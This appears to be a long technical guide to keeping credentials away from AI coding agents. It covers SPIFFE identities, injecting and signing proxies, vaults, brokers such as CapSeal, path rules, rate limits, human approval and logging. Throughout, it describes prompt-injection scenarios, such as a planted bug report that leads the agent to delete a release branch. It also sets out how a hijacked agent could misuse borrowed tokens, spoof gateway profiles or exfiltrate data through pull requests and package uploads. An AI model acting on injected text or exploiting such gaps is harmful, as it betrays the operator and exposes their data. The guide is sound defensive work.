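Suppose the coding agent starts a subagent to write tests, and the tests install a malicious package. The agent, the subagent and the package's script can all send requests to port 9400, and the ticket service receives the same SPIFFE ID for all of them. An exchanged token doesn't help if the sidecar attaches the same one to every request, because all three callers then appear as `billing-7` acting for Priya. The log would record the script's changes under her name.

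SPIFFE describes a workload and its sidecar as a combined security boundary, so the sidecar may authenticate any request the workload makes. That assumption is sensible for a conventional server, because the same team wrote and reviewed the code on both sides. It doesn't hold for an agent's sandbox, which exists because the operator doesn't trust what runs inside it.

The identity can be even less specific. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, an undated post from the networking company Solo.io, explains that in Istio, a widely used service mesh, the SPIFFE ID comes from the Kubernetes service account. If a company runs four copies of a trading agent under one service account, all four have the same identity. If one of them starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., an auditor can't tell from the certificate which one it was. OpenAI's shared package credential caused a similar problem.

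If a proxy on the host serves several sandboxes, SPIFFE warns that the standard Workload API would treat the proxy as the workload, so every agent behind it would present the proxy's identity. Moving the proxy out of the pod is still often a good idea, because it keeps the key further from the agent's code.

### Giving each agent its own identity

The Solo.io post proposes adding an instance number to each identifier, so that the four trading agents become `/instance/001` to `/instance/004`. It argues that copies of an agent can behave differently even when they run the same code, because each has its own context and history. This supports separate names in the log more than separate permissions, since all four have the same job. The post doesn't explain how to write access rules for identities that appear and disappear during the day. One rule could cover everything under `/trading-agent-sa/`,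 with the instance number used only for logging and revocation.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that creates an identity each time it launches an agent. The platform uses a network system called OpenZiti instead of SPIFFE, but the principle is similar. When a user sends a message in a new conversation, the platform requests a certificate-based identity and starts a pod for that user and task. A proxy sidecar connects the pod to the platform's services with mutual TLS. The gateway reads the identity from the connection and passes it to the services behind it, so each service can identify the calling agent. By default, the platform stops the pod and deletes the identity after five idle minutes.

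In the running example, this would let the ticket service distinguish the agent fixing bug 1042 from another fixing bug 1043, even if both used the same image and worked for Priya. The operator could revoke one agent's access without stopping the other. Agyn also puts the secrets for tools in separate containers, each with its own files and processes, so code in the agent's container can't read them directly.

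The new identity still covers everything in the agent's container, including subagents and malicious packages. The tool containers share the pod's loopback interface, so the operator should also check whether their traffic goes out under the agent's identity. Agyn deletes the identity when a pod stops but keeps the agent's files for the next pod. A malicious package could leave a script in those files that runs under the next pod's identity, and the log would not show that the two identities were connected.

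Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company that makes Agyn, conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They support this by comparing product features, without testing any attacks. They also list narrower network policies and wider coverage of the permission system as unfinished work, and both directly affect which services an agent can reach.

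SPIFFE has drafted a separate interface for a proxy shared by several sandboxes. The proxy, which SPIFFE calls a broker, must specify the workload whose identity it is requesting. The ticket service would then identify the caller as `billing-7` instead of the proxy. SPIFFE labels this interface "incubating", so it may change, and operators' software may not support it. The broker must also correctly identify which sandbox sent each request, and anyone who breaks into it could obtain the identities of all the workloads it serves.

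The operator can divide a single sandbox further. According to SPIFFE, giving each process its own identity is usually desirable, and SPIRE can recognise processes by user ID. The operator could run the harness as one user and the test suite as another, and have the sidecar accept ticket requests only from the harness. This would stop the malicious test package from calling the ticket service itself, provided it can't switch users. A subagent running inside the harness's process would still look the same as its parent.

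Token exchange can record a chain of agents by nesting one `act` field inside another. If the coding agent delegates work to a subagent with its own identity, the token can name the subagent as the current actor and the coding agent as the previous one. But under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level fields, and treat earlier actors as informational. A ticket service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse the subagent because of which agent started it. The chain is reliable only if the two agents can't use each other's identities, which in practice means running them in separate sandboxes.

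None of these methods detects prompt injection. If text in a bug report causes the coding agent to close every open ticket, the requests still come from the right process, in the right sandbox, with a genuine certificate and Priya's name in the token. *Agent Trust Enforcement for Autonomous AI Systems* (Sharif, 2026) notes that SPIFFE establishes who a workload is but doesn't determine what it may do, and proposes a system of trust levels to fill this gap. The paper is an individual draft from August with no standing as a standard, and Sharif works for a security company.

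The most practical arrangement for the coding agent is one sandbox and one identity per ticket, with the private key and Priya's token kept outside the sandbox. A subagent that needs different permissions should get its own sandbox. A subagent that only helps with the same bug can share its parent's identity, as long as the operator accepts that the two can't be told apart in the ticket service's log.

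## Services that need more than an added header

When a coding agent uploads a log to an object store that requires a signature on each request, the proxy can't simply put the secret key in the `Authorization` header. It has to use the key to compute the signature from the request's contents. Databases and SSH servers pose a similar problem at login, when the client uses its secret to answer a challenge. In each case, a program outside the sandbox has to do the calculation so that the agent never holds the secret.

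### How Amazon's signatures work

Suppose the object store is Amazon's S3, which uses AWS Signature Version 4 (SigV4). The client has an access key ID, which isn't secret, and a secret access key. It derives a signing key from the secret with HMAC-SHA256, a function that combines a key and a message into a short value that doesn't reveal the key:

```
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, "20261007")
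k2          = HMAC(k1, "us-east-1")
k3          = HMAC(k2, "s3")
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
```

The signing key therefore belongs to one date, one region and one service. Next, the client writes the request in a standard form, which contains the method, path, query string, chosen headers, a list of those headers' names, and a SHA-256 hash of the body. It hashes this text and signs the result, with a line break between the parts:

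```
string to sign = "AWS4-HMAC-SHA256"
                 time of the request
                 "20261007/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request"
                 SHA256(request in standard form)
signature      = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

The `Authorization` header contains the access key ID, the date, region and service, the names of the signed headers, and the signature. Amazon uses the ID to look up the secret, repeats the calculation on the request it received, and rejects the request if the signatures differ. Changing one character in the path, the body or a signed header causes a rejection.

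### Signing the log upload outside the sandbox

Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin*, the documentation for part of a credential proxy, points out that substituting a placeholder can't work here. The client uses the placeholder secret in the calculation but never sends it, so the proxy has nothing to replace. The proxy has to discard the signature and make a new one. For the test log, the steps are as follows (the bucket name is illustrative):

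1. The client in the sandbox has the word `placeholder` for both keys, as NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing*, a guide to the chip company's agent sandboxes, recommends. It signs a request to `PUT /1042/test.log` at `example-logs.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`.
2. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the destination, and deletes the agent's `Authorization` header.
3. The proxy makes any other changes, such as adding the session token that temporary credentials require.
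4. The proxy signs the finished request with the real key and sends it to S3.

Signing has to come last because any later change to the request could invalidate the signature. Anthropic's *Connect a service that isn't in the list*, which covers the proxy for its Slack agent, warns that a customer's own proxy can invalidate the signature by adding, removing or reordering headers on the way to Amazon. Amazon then returns the error `SignatureDoesNotMatch`.

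The proxy also needs to know which region and service to sign for, and products get this information from different places. The table includes Aembit, which sells access management for software.

| Proxy | Source of the region and service | Uploads with a signature for each chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hostname | Not supported |
| NVIDIA | Region from the hostname or the operator's policy, service from the policy | Not supported |
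| Varlock | The agent's placeholder signature | Blocked |
| Aembit | Region from the hostname | Supported, according to Aembit |

Most of the practical difficulties involve the request body. To hash an upload, the proxy has to receive all of it before sending the signed headers. NVIDIA's proxy holds up to 10 MiB and rejects anything larger, so a 40 MiB log would fail. The proxy can instead put `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` where the hash would go and stream the body through. The signature then doesn't cover the log's contents, but TLS still protects them between the proxy and S3, so this is a reasonable choice for large logs.

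Amazon's clients can also split an upload into chunks and sign each chunk, with each signature depending on the previous one. The proxy would then have to replace signatures throughout the body. Varlock notes that current Amazon client libraries default to chunked uploads that its proxy can't re-sign, so the agent's first upload may fail. Setting `requestChecksumCalculation` to `WHEN_REQUIRED` fixes this. NVIDIA recommends its unsigned mode for clients that sign each chunk, but the body may still contain the old chunk signatures, so the operator should download a test file and compare it with the original.

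The operator should also limit which Amazon services the proxy signs for. Amazon's Security Token Service (STS) issues temporary credentials in its replies, and a sample policy in NVIDIA's guide gives the sandbox full access to STS. If the proxy's key belongs to an ordinary Amazon user, the agent could request a session token and receive working credentials inside the sandbox, even though the proxy never revealed its own key. Varlock signs for every service unless the operator sets `allowedServices`, which should contain only `s3` for the coding agent.

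The key in the proxy can often be temporary too. Anthropic recommends long-lived keys for its basic AWS connection, because an administrator has to re-enter temporary ones whenever they expire. But it also offers a connection that stores no access key and instead signs in to a role in the customer's AWS account with a short-lived identity token that names the organisation and the agent. This second connection is the better choice where it is available.

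If the operator doesn't want to run a signing proxy, a trusted program outside the sandbox can create a pre-signed URL for the log. This is a web address whose signature permits one kind of request to one path until it expires. Anyone who copies the address can use it, but only for that upload. Varlock blocks pre-signed URLs and Aembit doesn't support them, so the operator can't send these requests through either company's signing proxy.

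### Logging in to a database

PostgreSQL, a common database, doesn't use HTTP, so its login has no headers. Recent versions normally use a method called SCRAM, in which the client proves that it knows the password without sending it:

1. The client sends a random value.
2. The server replies with its own random value and instructions for turning the password into a key.
3. The client uses the key to compute a proof from the messages so far.
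4. The server checks the proof and returns one of its own, which the client checks in turn.

If the client in the sandbox has a placeholder password, the proxy has to complete two logins. It acts as the database for the client and accepts the placeholder, then logs in to the real database with the real password. After that it can relay queries and results. Correcting the client's proof in step 3 would not be enough, because the client would check the server's proof in step 4 against the placeholder and reject it.

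The proxy needs separate support for each database protocol. Aembit says it can supply stored secrets for services including PostgreSQL, MySQL and Redis.

Once logged in, the agent may be able to create a credential for itself. PostgreSQL lets ordinary users change their own passwords, so code in the sandbox could choose a new one and use it from another machine. The operator can prevent this by configuring the database to accept logins to that account only from the proxy's address.

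None of this is necessary for a throwaway database of dummy data that the test suite starts inside the sandbox.

### Forwarding an SSH agent

When a client logs in to an SSH server with a key, it signs data that includes an identifier for that encrypted connection. A proxy between the sandbox and the server has a separate connection to each, with different identifiers, so it can't reuse the sandbox's signature. The proxy has to log in to the server itself, as with a database, and relay the session.

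Forwarding an SSH agent avoids this and keeps the key on the host, but any program in the sandbox that can reach the forwarded socket can request signatures. A malicious package could log in to every server that accepts the developer's key, or sign a commit in the developer's name. It could also add its own public key to a server's list of authorised keys to keep access after the sandbox is gone.

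OpenSSH, the usual SSH software, can restrict a key to named servers or ask the user to confirm each use. These settings help, but nobody can confirm a use when the coding agent runs unattended, and neither setting limits what a program does after it logs in. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) rejects forwarding for similar reasons and instead has a program outside the sandbox run the remote command.

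The coding agent can avoid SSH because GitHub also accepts git traffic over HTTPS. The operator can configure git to replace `git@github.com:` with `https://github.com/` in repository addresses, and the injecting proxy can then add the token.

### Where git keeps its token

Anthropic's account of Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, doesn't specify whether code in the sandbox can read the token that the platform configures the local git remote to use. If the token is part of the remote's address, it is visible in the git configuration, as GitHub warns, and the agent can print it with `git remote get-url origin`. If the remote points to a proxy that adds the token later, the same command shows only the proxy's address, perhaps with a limited credential for the proxy.

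The evidence favours a proxy. *Managed Agents*, a reference file in a public software package that appears to come from Anthropic, describes a git proxy and states that code in the container can't read the token. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* explains how to replace the token during a session. A proxy would make this easy, but the platform could also do it by rewriting the git configuration.

Outside reviews don't settle whether the agent can read the Git token. The security firm Pluto Security examined the service from inside a sandbox and found that credentials in Anthropic's vault never entered the sandbox, but that the agent could read any mounted file. A token in `.git/config` would therefore be exposed. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki describes the token as embedded in the local remote but concludes that code in the sandbox can't access any credentials.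 The post doesn't report a test of the remote.

An operator can check this in a few minutes by running `git remote -v` and `git config --list --show-origin` inside a session. If either command shows a credential, the operator should try it against GitHub from another machine. If it works there, the agent can steal it.

Claude Code on the web uses a separate git proxy, which Anthropic says keeps GitHub credentials out of the session's virtual machine. This proxy has to parse git's protocol as well as HTTP. When the agent pushes code, the branch name is in the body of the request, next to the identifiers of the old and new commits. If the new identifier is all zeros, the request deletes the branch. A proxy that reads only the address and headers can't distinguish a deletion from an ordinary push.

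The proxy's rules seem to have changed. In October 2025, Anthropic gave the example of the proxy making sure the agent pushed only to the configured branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy rejects tags and branch deletions but doesn't limit which branches a push can update. An operator who wants to confine the coding agent to `fix-1042` therefore has to set branch rules on GitHub.

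The proxy accepts GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It blocks GraphQL, an interface in which each query names its repository in the request body, so commands such as `gh pr` fail and the agent has to use `gh api` instead. Users lose some of this protection if they set `GH_TOKEN` themselves, because the platform passes that token unchanged into the sandbox, where any program can read it.

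### Tools behind a vault

An agent in Managed Agents can push its branch with git, but the *Managed Agents* file says it needs another way to open the pull request. For that, it uses an MCP (Model Context Protocol) server with named tools such as `create_pull_request`. The agent supplies the arguments, and the server makes the request to GitHub.

The credential for this server is in a vault outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, each MCP credential is stored under its server's address. When the agent calls the tool, the call goes to a dedicated proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the server. Anthropic says the harness never receives these credentials. Docker has a similar gateway on the host, which authenticates to MCP servers for its sandboxes.

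The session token still needs protection. Someone who stole it might be able to call the session's tools until the proxy stopped accepting it, although the GitHub token would remain in the vault. Pluto concludes that with the vault in place, an attacker can still misuse the agent's tools but can't steal the credentials behind them.

Zuplo, which sells API gateways, notes that the vault's MCP credentials are all bearer tokens. So they can't open the mutual TLS connection that the internal ticket service requires. The operator could put an MCP server in front of the ticket service, give the server the client certificate, and store a separate token for the server in the vault. The MCP specification forbids servers from passing a caller's token on to another service, so the server needs its own credential for the ticket service anyway. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a way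 to reach such a server inside a private network through a single outbound connection, though this feature is still in research preview.

The vault doesn't protect users from one another. hi120ki quotes a warning from Anthropic's console that anyone with API access to the workspace can use a stored credential in a session. A colleague could therefore start an agent with Priya's vault and read tickets that only her team may see. The company needs its own program to start sessions, and that program should choose the vault based on who has logged in, not on an identifier the user supplies. Ordinary users shouldn't have the workspace's API key, because they could use it to bypass the program.

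### CapSeal and brokers that perform the action

A broker keeps the credential and carries out a whole action for the agent. In Jin and colleagues' prototype, the agent first requests a capability, which is permission for one kind of action within set limits. If the broker's policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session. The agent then sends the handle with the details of the action, and the broker checks them, performs the action with the credential, and returns the result. Each call includes a sequence number, a random value and a timestamp, so a copy of an earlier call won't work.

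For an HTTP request, the capability specifies the method, host and path, and can require the body to have certain fields. A capability for opening a pull request, for example, could let the agent choose the title and branch but accept only `main` as the target. Unlike a proxy that only adds a header, the broker would refuse a request to merge the pull request or change the repository's settings.

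An SSH capability limits the server, the user, the start of the command, the number of arguments and the amount of output. The broker also compares the server's key with a stored copy, so the agent can't redirect the command to an impostor. The paper's sample request gives this stored key as `ssh-ed25519`, which is only the name of a key type and may be an abbreviation. An operator who copies the example would need to substitute the full key.

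These limits are easy to set too loosely. A capability that permits `find` with up to three arguments also permits `find /srv -delete`. The agent proposes the limits in its own request, so the policy has to reject overly broad requests, even when the agent gives a plausible reason.

The abstract, from April 2026, describes the prototype and an evaluation plan, but the paper also reports results. Using scripted prompts and local servers, the researchers compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. When prompted for an API key, the other two systems revealed it every time and CapSeal never did. CapSeal's design almost guarantees this, because an agent can't print a key it doesn't have. In the equivalent SSH test, none of the three systems leaked the key.

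The tests of unauthorised use are less informative because the systems without a broker did as well as CapSeal. Scripts tried to use the credentials with a forbidden host, path or command, and all three systems had a misuse rate of zero (the reported 95% confidence interval is 0 to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials). The tests therefore provide no evidence that CapSeal's limits prevent misuse. Those limits are the main reason to choose a broker over a simpler proxy.

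CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, based on 500 trials of each with local servers. The SSH figure excludes the time needed to connect and log in.

A broker takes more work to set up because somebody has to define every action. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that workflows built on SSH forwarding would have to change. For the coding agent, a broker makes most sense for opening pull requests and updating tickets, which need only a few kinds of request. It would be a poor way to install packages or fetch test data, because those tasks involve many different requests that an ordinary proxy can handle.

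## Limiting what the agent can do with the access it is lent

An agent that can't read a token can still use it, because the proxy adds the token to the agent's requests. In ZenML's demonstration, any call to a permitted host gets the real header, whatever its path or method. Suppose planted text in a bug report leads the coding agent to send the second of these requests as well as the first (the branch name is illustrative):

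```
POST /repos/example-co/billing/pulls
DELETE /repos/example-co/billing/git/refs/heads/release-3
```

The first opens a pull request and the second deletes a release branch. A proxy that checks only for `api.github.com` authenticates both.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem. Hardy had seen it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

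The compiler had two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy rejects the idea of having the compiler check file names, because somebody would have to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

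Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

An injecting proxy is in the same position as the compiler. The GitHub token corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the address in the agent's request corresponds to the file name. The request's bytes are the same whether it serves Priya's instructions or a stranger's, so the proxy can't distinguish the two. The same problem arises one step earlier, because the agent reads her instructions and the stranger's bug report as one stream of text. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argues that the way an agent works makes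 it a confused deputy, even when it is configured correctly.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents too. They would help less here than at Tymshare, because a hijacked agent will use whichever capability suits the attacker, while Hardy's compiler was not malicious and would have used the right one for each file. The operator still has to decide which capabilities to give the agent for each ticket. CapSeal's brokered actions come close to Hardy's idea, and an ordinary proxy can approximate it with narrow rules for each sandbox.

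### Anthropic's objection to narrow tokens

In its post on Managed Agents, Anthropic calls narrow scoping an obvious mitigation but objects that it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". The concern is that a more capable model may find a use for the remaining permissions that nobody foresaw. The post draws a parallel with harness design, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added resets, which turned out to be useless with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's remedy is to make tokens unreachable from the sandbox.

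The table compares that remedy with scoping in a setup where the proxy checks only the host and the narrow token gives write access only to the billing repository.

| What a hijacked agent tries | Broad token in the sandbox | Broad token in the proxy | Narrow token in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the token and use it elsewhere | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Read another private repository | Works | Works | Fails |
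| Push bad code to an unprotected branch | Works | Works | Works |
| Put confidential data in a pull request | Works | Works | Works |

Moving the token out of the sandbox only stops the agent from copying it. Somebody still has to judge what the agent can do with a limited token through the proxy, so this setup still relies on the assumption Anthropic objects to. That judgement went wrong with OpenAI's research agents, which used a credential for fetching packages to build a message board.

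Anthropic's objection also applies only to the permissions that a narrow token keeps. GitHub blocks any other use of the token, so even a more capable model can't use it to read an excluded repository unless the model finds a flaw in GitHub's checks. Scoping is therefore still worth using, although the objection is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

A proxy that adds the model API key to requests for every path on the host could also let an attacker start the unrestricted sessions that worried Anthropic. If the key also permits starting hosted agents, code in the sandbox can start them without seeing the key.

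Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, an individual internet draft that was due to expire in September, proposes giving agents short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, notes that the draft treats an injecting proxy as the fallback, and argues for the reverse order. GitHub and most other services don't check who is presenting a token, so an agent that holds a short-lived token still holds a reusable secret. Posta's company sells such a proxy, but the argument is right for the coding agent's GitHub access. CB4A also separates the component that decides whether to allow a request from the one that supplies the credential, so a break-in at the first doesn't expose any secrets.

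### A separate identity and credential for each agent

A proxy can apply different limits to different agents only if it can tell them apart. In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says he would give every agent its own identity. If an agent is working for one person, each request should also name that person, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. Thakker rules out lending the agent a person's login, because the agent could then reach everything that person can, and the logs couldn't show which of them had acted.

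The coding agent works for Priya, so its requests should carry both its name and hers, as the exchanged token does for the ticket service. GitHub doesn't accept that kind of token, but Posta describes how a gateway can obtain a GitHub token for each person instead. When Priya's agent first calls GitHub, the gateway has no token for her, so it refuses the request and returns a web address, which she opens in her browser to approve the access. The gateway then stores the tokens under her identity and the name of the service, and adds the access token to later calls. It uses the same token for every agent working for Priya, so only the gateway's own rules can give those agents different permissions.

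Those rules don't restrict an agent that can choose which ones apply to it. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes an open-source gateway from Tuskira. An agent sends it a key and the name of a profile, which determines the tools the agent may use. The gateway checks the profile on each call, so it refuses calls to tools the agent was never shown, even if an attacker gets the agent to try. But until the operator binds a key to a profile, anyone with that key can put any profile's name in a request header and get that profile's permissions.

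A hijacked agent can send a different profile name from inside the sandbox, so this danger exists even without the leaked key that Help Net Security describes. The operator should bind each key to one profile, then try the key with another profile's name to confirm that the gateway refuses it.

Identifying callers by API key can also merge callers that the operator meant to keep separate. Affinidi's *Configure per-caller Credential Delegation*, documentation for a similar product, notes that an API key carries no information about a user. Depending on a setting, the product treats each key as a separate caller or treats all the keys in one stored secret as a single caller with one shared set of tokens. In the second case, two developers could end up using the same GitHub account.

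Thakker also warns that a shared credential behind a proxy makes every agent look identical in the logs, and that forwarding a caller's token from service to service gives a thief more places to steal it. Thakker's warning that a vault on the agent's own host only moves the secret is a little too strong. If the agent runs in a virtual machine and the vault runs outside it, as in Docker's product, an attacker has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the secret.

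### The smallest scope the service offers

GitHub's older tokens are poorly suited to agents. According to GitHub (2022), the classic `repo` scope gives lasting access to all the data in every private repository the user can reach. Fine-grained tokens expire, and their owner can set each of more than 50 permissions to no access, read, or read and write. An agent could therefore have a token that only lets it read issues.

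The coding agent needs to read issues, write code and write pull requests in one repository. Even these permissions allow more than the job requires. Permission to write code lets the agent push the branch `fix-1042`, but it also lets the agent push to other branches or delete them. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests* explains that a pull request is a type of issue, and that clients set its labels and assignees through the issues API. An agent that labels its own pull request may therefore need access that extends to other people's issues.

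GitHub's branch protection can narrow the agent's access further. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* shows that only the two highest roles, maintain and admin, may push to protected branches, although newer rulesets have separate exceptions. The agent should have its own account with the write role, because a token created by an administrator could carry that person's permission to push to `main`.

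GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists several things fine-grained tokens can't do, including access GitHub's package registry or more than one organisation at once. If the coding agent needs private packages, it is safer for the operator to keep the fine-grained token for the API and add a second credential, limited to reading packages, than to replace the fine-grained token with a classic one. The proxy adds the second credential only to requests sent to the registry's address.

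### Rules for the coding agent

The proxy can then refuse requests that the token would permit. fnox, an open-source tool that fetches secrets from stores such as 1Password, has a compact format for such rules. According to fnox's *Credential proxy*, it replaces a placeholder only if the host, method, path and header all match a rule. In this illustrative configuration, the addresses ending in `example.com` and beginning with `10.` are invented:

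```toml
[proxy]
egress = "strict"
allow_domains = ["packages.example.com"]  # internal mirror
allow_private = ["10.20.4.7"]             # the mirror's address

[[proxy.rules]]                           # model API
secret = "ANTHROPIC_API_KEY"
domain = "api.anthropic.com"
header = "x-api-key"
methods = ["POST"]
paths = ["/v1/messages"]

[[proxy.rules]]                           # read issues and pull requests
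secret = "GITHUB_TOKEN"
domain = "api.github.com"
header = "authorization"
methods = ["GET"]
paths = ["/repos/example-co/billing/issues/**",
         "/repos/example-co/billing/pulls/**"]

[[proxy.rules]]                           # open a pull request
secret = "GITHUB_TOKEN"
domain = "api.github.com"
header = "authorization"
methods = ["POST"]
paths = ["/repos/example-co/billing/pulls"]
```

The `strict` setting, which is the default, blocks every host without a rule. The separate rules for GET and POST let the agent read issues without being able to create or edit them. Running `fnox proxy rules` prints the effective rules without fetching any secrets. The operator should compare the proxy's decisions with a list like this one:

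| Request from the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `POST /repos/example-co/billing/pulls` | Token added |
| `PUT /repos/example-co/billing/pulls/57/merge` | Refused |
| `PUT /repos/example-co/billing/contents/invoice.py` | Refused |
| `POST /repos/attacker/notes/issues` | Refused |

The third request would change a file through the API without using git, so a team that restricts only git pushes can miss it. The fourth would publish text in a stranger's repository. Because fnox also forwards requests that contain no placeholder, an attacker could supply a different GitHub token, but the path rule would still limit the request to the company's repository. The rule for the model API is also narrow because, if the API also stores uploaded files, a rule that allowed the whole host would let code in the sandbox send files to an attacker's account with the attacker's own key.

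Pushing the branch needs another rule, for `github.com` and the repository's git address. fnox doesn't accept chunked uploads, which git uses for larger pushes, so those pushes may have to go through another proxy.

fnox can't authenticate to the other two services, because it only fills in a header or a query parameter. The ticket sidecar should permit `GET /tickets/1042` and `PATCH /tickets/1042/status`, assuming those are the service's paths. The signing proxy should permit GET requests for the test data and PUT requests under `/1042/` in the log bucket. With one sandbox per ticket, the program that starts the sandbox can fill in the ticket number.

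According to Thakker, most lists of permitted hosts fail at package downloads, because operators add the public registries, where anyone can publish. fnox's documentation uses `registry.npmjs.org` as an example of a host to let through without credentials. fnox doesn't inspect or log that traffic, so a malicious script could use an attacker's registry account to upload the company's code inside a package. Pointing the agent at an internal mirror, as in the configuration above, closes most of this gap.

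A system that refuses an agent's request should also tell the agent why. In a tutorial from NVIDIA, Claude tries to push a file to GitHub and fails because the default policy is read-only, though the credentials are valid. An agent that mistakes this for a login problem may look for another token.

### What a path rule can't see

The proxy permits `POST /repos/example-co/billing/pulls` whether the pull request's description explains the rounding fix or contains a customer list. According to fnox's documentation, its sandbox limits where credentials can go, "not what an allowed request says". A broker like CapSeal can restrict the other fields, but the description must be free text to be useful to a reviewer.

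A GET request can also carry data out in its query string. Thakker doubts that network controls can solve this, because approving a host means trusting the platform but not everyone who can write on it. Thakker thinks filters for suspicious content are worth having, but an attacker needs only one variant that they miss.

GraphQL defeats path rules completely. GitHub's *Forming calls with GraphQL* explains that every operation goes to `https://api.github.com/graphql`, and that reads and changes both use POST. Only the body differs:

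```
{"query": "query { viewer { login } }"}
{"query": "mutation { deleteRef(input: {refId: \"...\"}) { clientMutationId } }"}
```

The first fetches the user's name and the second deletes a branch. A proxy that reads the body can distinguish them, and NVIDIA's *Policy Schema* has a separate type of rule for GraphQL. Restricting such operations to one repository is harder. In GitHub's example of adding a reaction to an issue, the client identifies the issue only by a string such as `MDU6SXNzdWUyMzEzOTE1NTE=`, which doesn't name the repository, so the proxy would have to look up the string before applying a rule.

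Coding agents run into this as soon as they use GitHub's command-line tool. *Pull request create failed*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, shows `gh pr create` stopping with a GraphQL error that names the operation `createPullRequest`. The rules above would also block the command, as Anthropic's git proxy does. Adding `/graphql` to the permitted paths would unblock it, but would also let the agent do anything the token permits. agentsh's *Policy Reference*, the manual for another tool that restricts agents, recommends allowing GraphQL services by host, which has the same drawback. For the coding agent, it is better to keep GraphQL blocked and open pull requests through the REST path.

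The forum post also shows why tokens still need narrow scopes. The error was "Resource not accessible by integration", so GitHub itself refused the operation because the credential lacked permission. GitHub applies a token's permissions to both GraphQL and REST, so a narrow token limits the agent even where a path rule doesn't.

### Rate, size and spending

Since the proxy can't judge what a request means, it should at least limit how much the agent can send. Suppose the rules permit requests of up to 64 KB at 30 a minute, which sounds modest. Over an eight-hour session, these illustrative limits allow

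64 KB × 30 × 60 × 8 = 921,600 KB, or about 922 MB.

That is more than the source code of many companies. fnox caps each request at 10 MiB but has no setting to limit how many requests the agent makes per minute. At 30 requests a minute, the cap would allow about 141 GiB in eight hours.

Limits per task work better than limits per minute. The coding agent needs one pull request for each ticket, perhaps three if it makes mistakes. Three requests of 64 KB carry 192 KB, about 1/4,800 of the total in the first calculation. This prevents bulk theft through pull requests, but a private key or a page of customer names still fits easily within the limit. The model API needs a much higher limit, because the agent sends it long passages of code at every step.

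agentgateway, the proxy that Posta writes about, can limit requests by user or by header and give each API key a budget of model tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. If the limit depends on a header that the sandbox sets, the agent can change the header to get a new allowance. The count should therefore depend on something the agent can't alter, such as the container's identity.

A spending limit is useful even without an attacker. In the costliest agent incident Thakker had seen that year, agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in 36 hours. If they spent at a steady rate, a $1,000 cap would have stopped them in under five minutes.

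### Human approval

Some actions can do harm even if the agent takes them only once, so limiting their number is not enough. Onyx, which sells an AI platform, describes a proxy that can allow a request, deny it or ask a person to approve it. In the last case, the proxy holds the request, shows the person what the agent is about to do, and attaches the credential only after they approve.

Thakker would require approval for each new software dependency and for anything that changes shared infrastructure or data, such as a deployment, a database migration or a deletion. More broadly, Thakker proposes that an agent that has read untrusted text should need approval before it sends data out or takes a consequential action. The coding agent reads a bug report at the start of every session, so this rule would cover every pull request it opens.

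Whether that is worth the interruption depends on who can read the repository. In a private repository, a colleague reviews the pull request anyway and can close it without much harm, as long as automated tests don't run the new code with their own credentials. In a public repository, a person should approve the pull request before the agent opens it, because anyone can read the description as soon as it appears, and closing the pull request doesn't take the data back.

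The proxy should show the approver the actual request rather than the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent may write a misleading one. It should then send exactly the bytes the approver saw and approved. The approval step can't be in the coding agent's harness, because the harness runs inside the sandbox, where malicious code could bypass it. Thakker wants the harness to enforce a policy on the agent's commands, but would place branch protection, network rules and access to credentials in other systems, so that they still hold if the agent gets around the policy.

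People stop reading approval prompts when there are too many, which makes their approval meaningless. Often the agent doesn't need the permission, and merging is the clearest case. The rules above never let the agent merge through the API. Priya or a colleague merges the code from their own account after reading it.

### Logs that name an agent and a person

fnox records the method, host and path of each request it handles, the secret it added, and the reason for any refusal. NVIDIA's sandbox also records which program tried to open a blocked connection. That can help to separate a test script from git, although a malicious script can run git or curl itself. Neither record is enough to trace a request to Priya unless the operator adds her name and the ticket. A fuller entry might look like this (illustrative):

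```
{"agent": "billing-7", "person": "priya@example.com", "ticket": 1042,
 "method": "POST", "path": "/repos/example-co/billing/pulls",
 "rule": "open-pull-request", "credential": "github-billing",
 "request_bytes": 2140, "status": 201}
```

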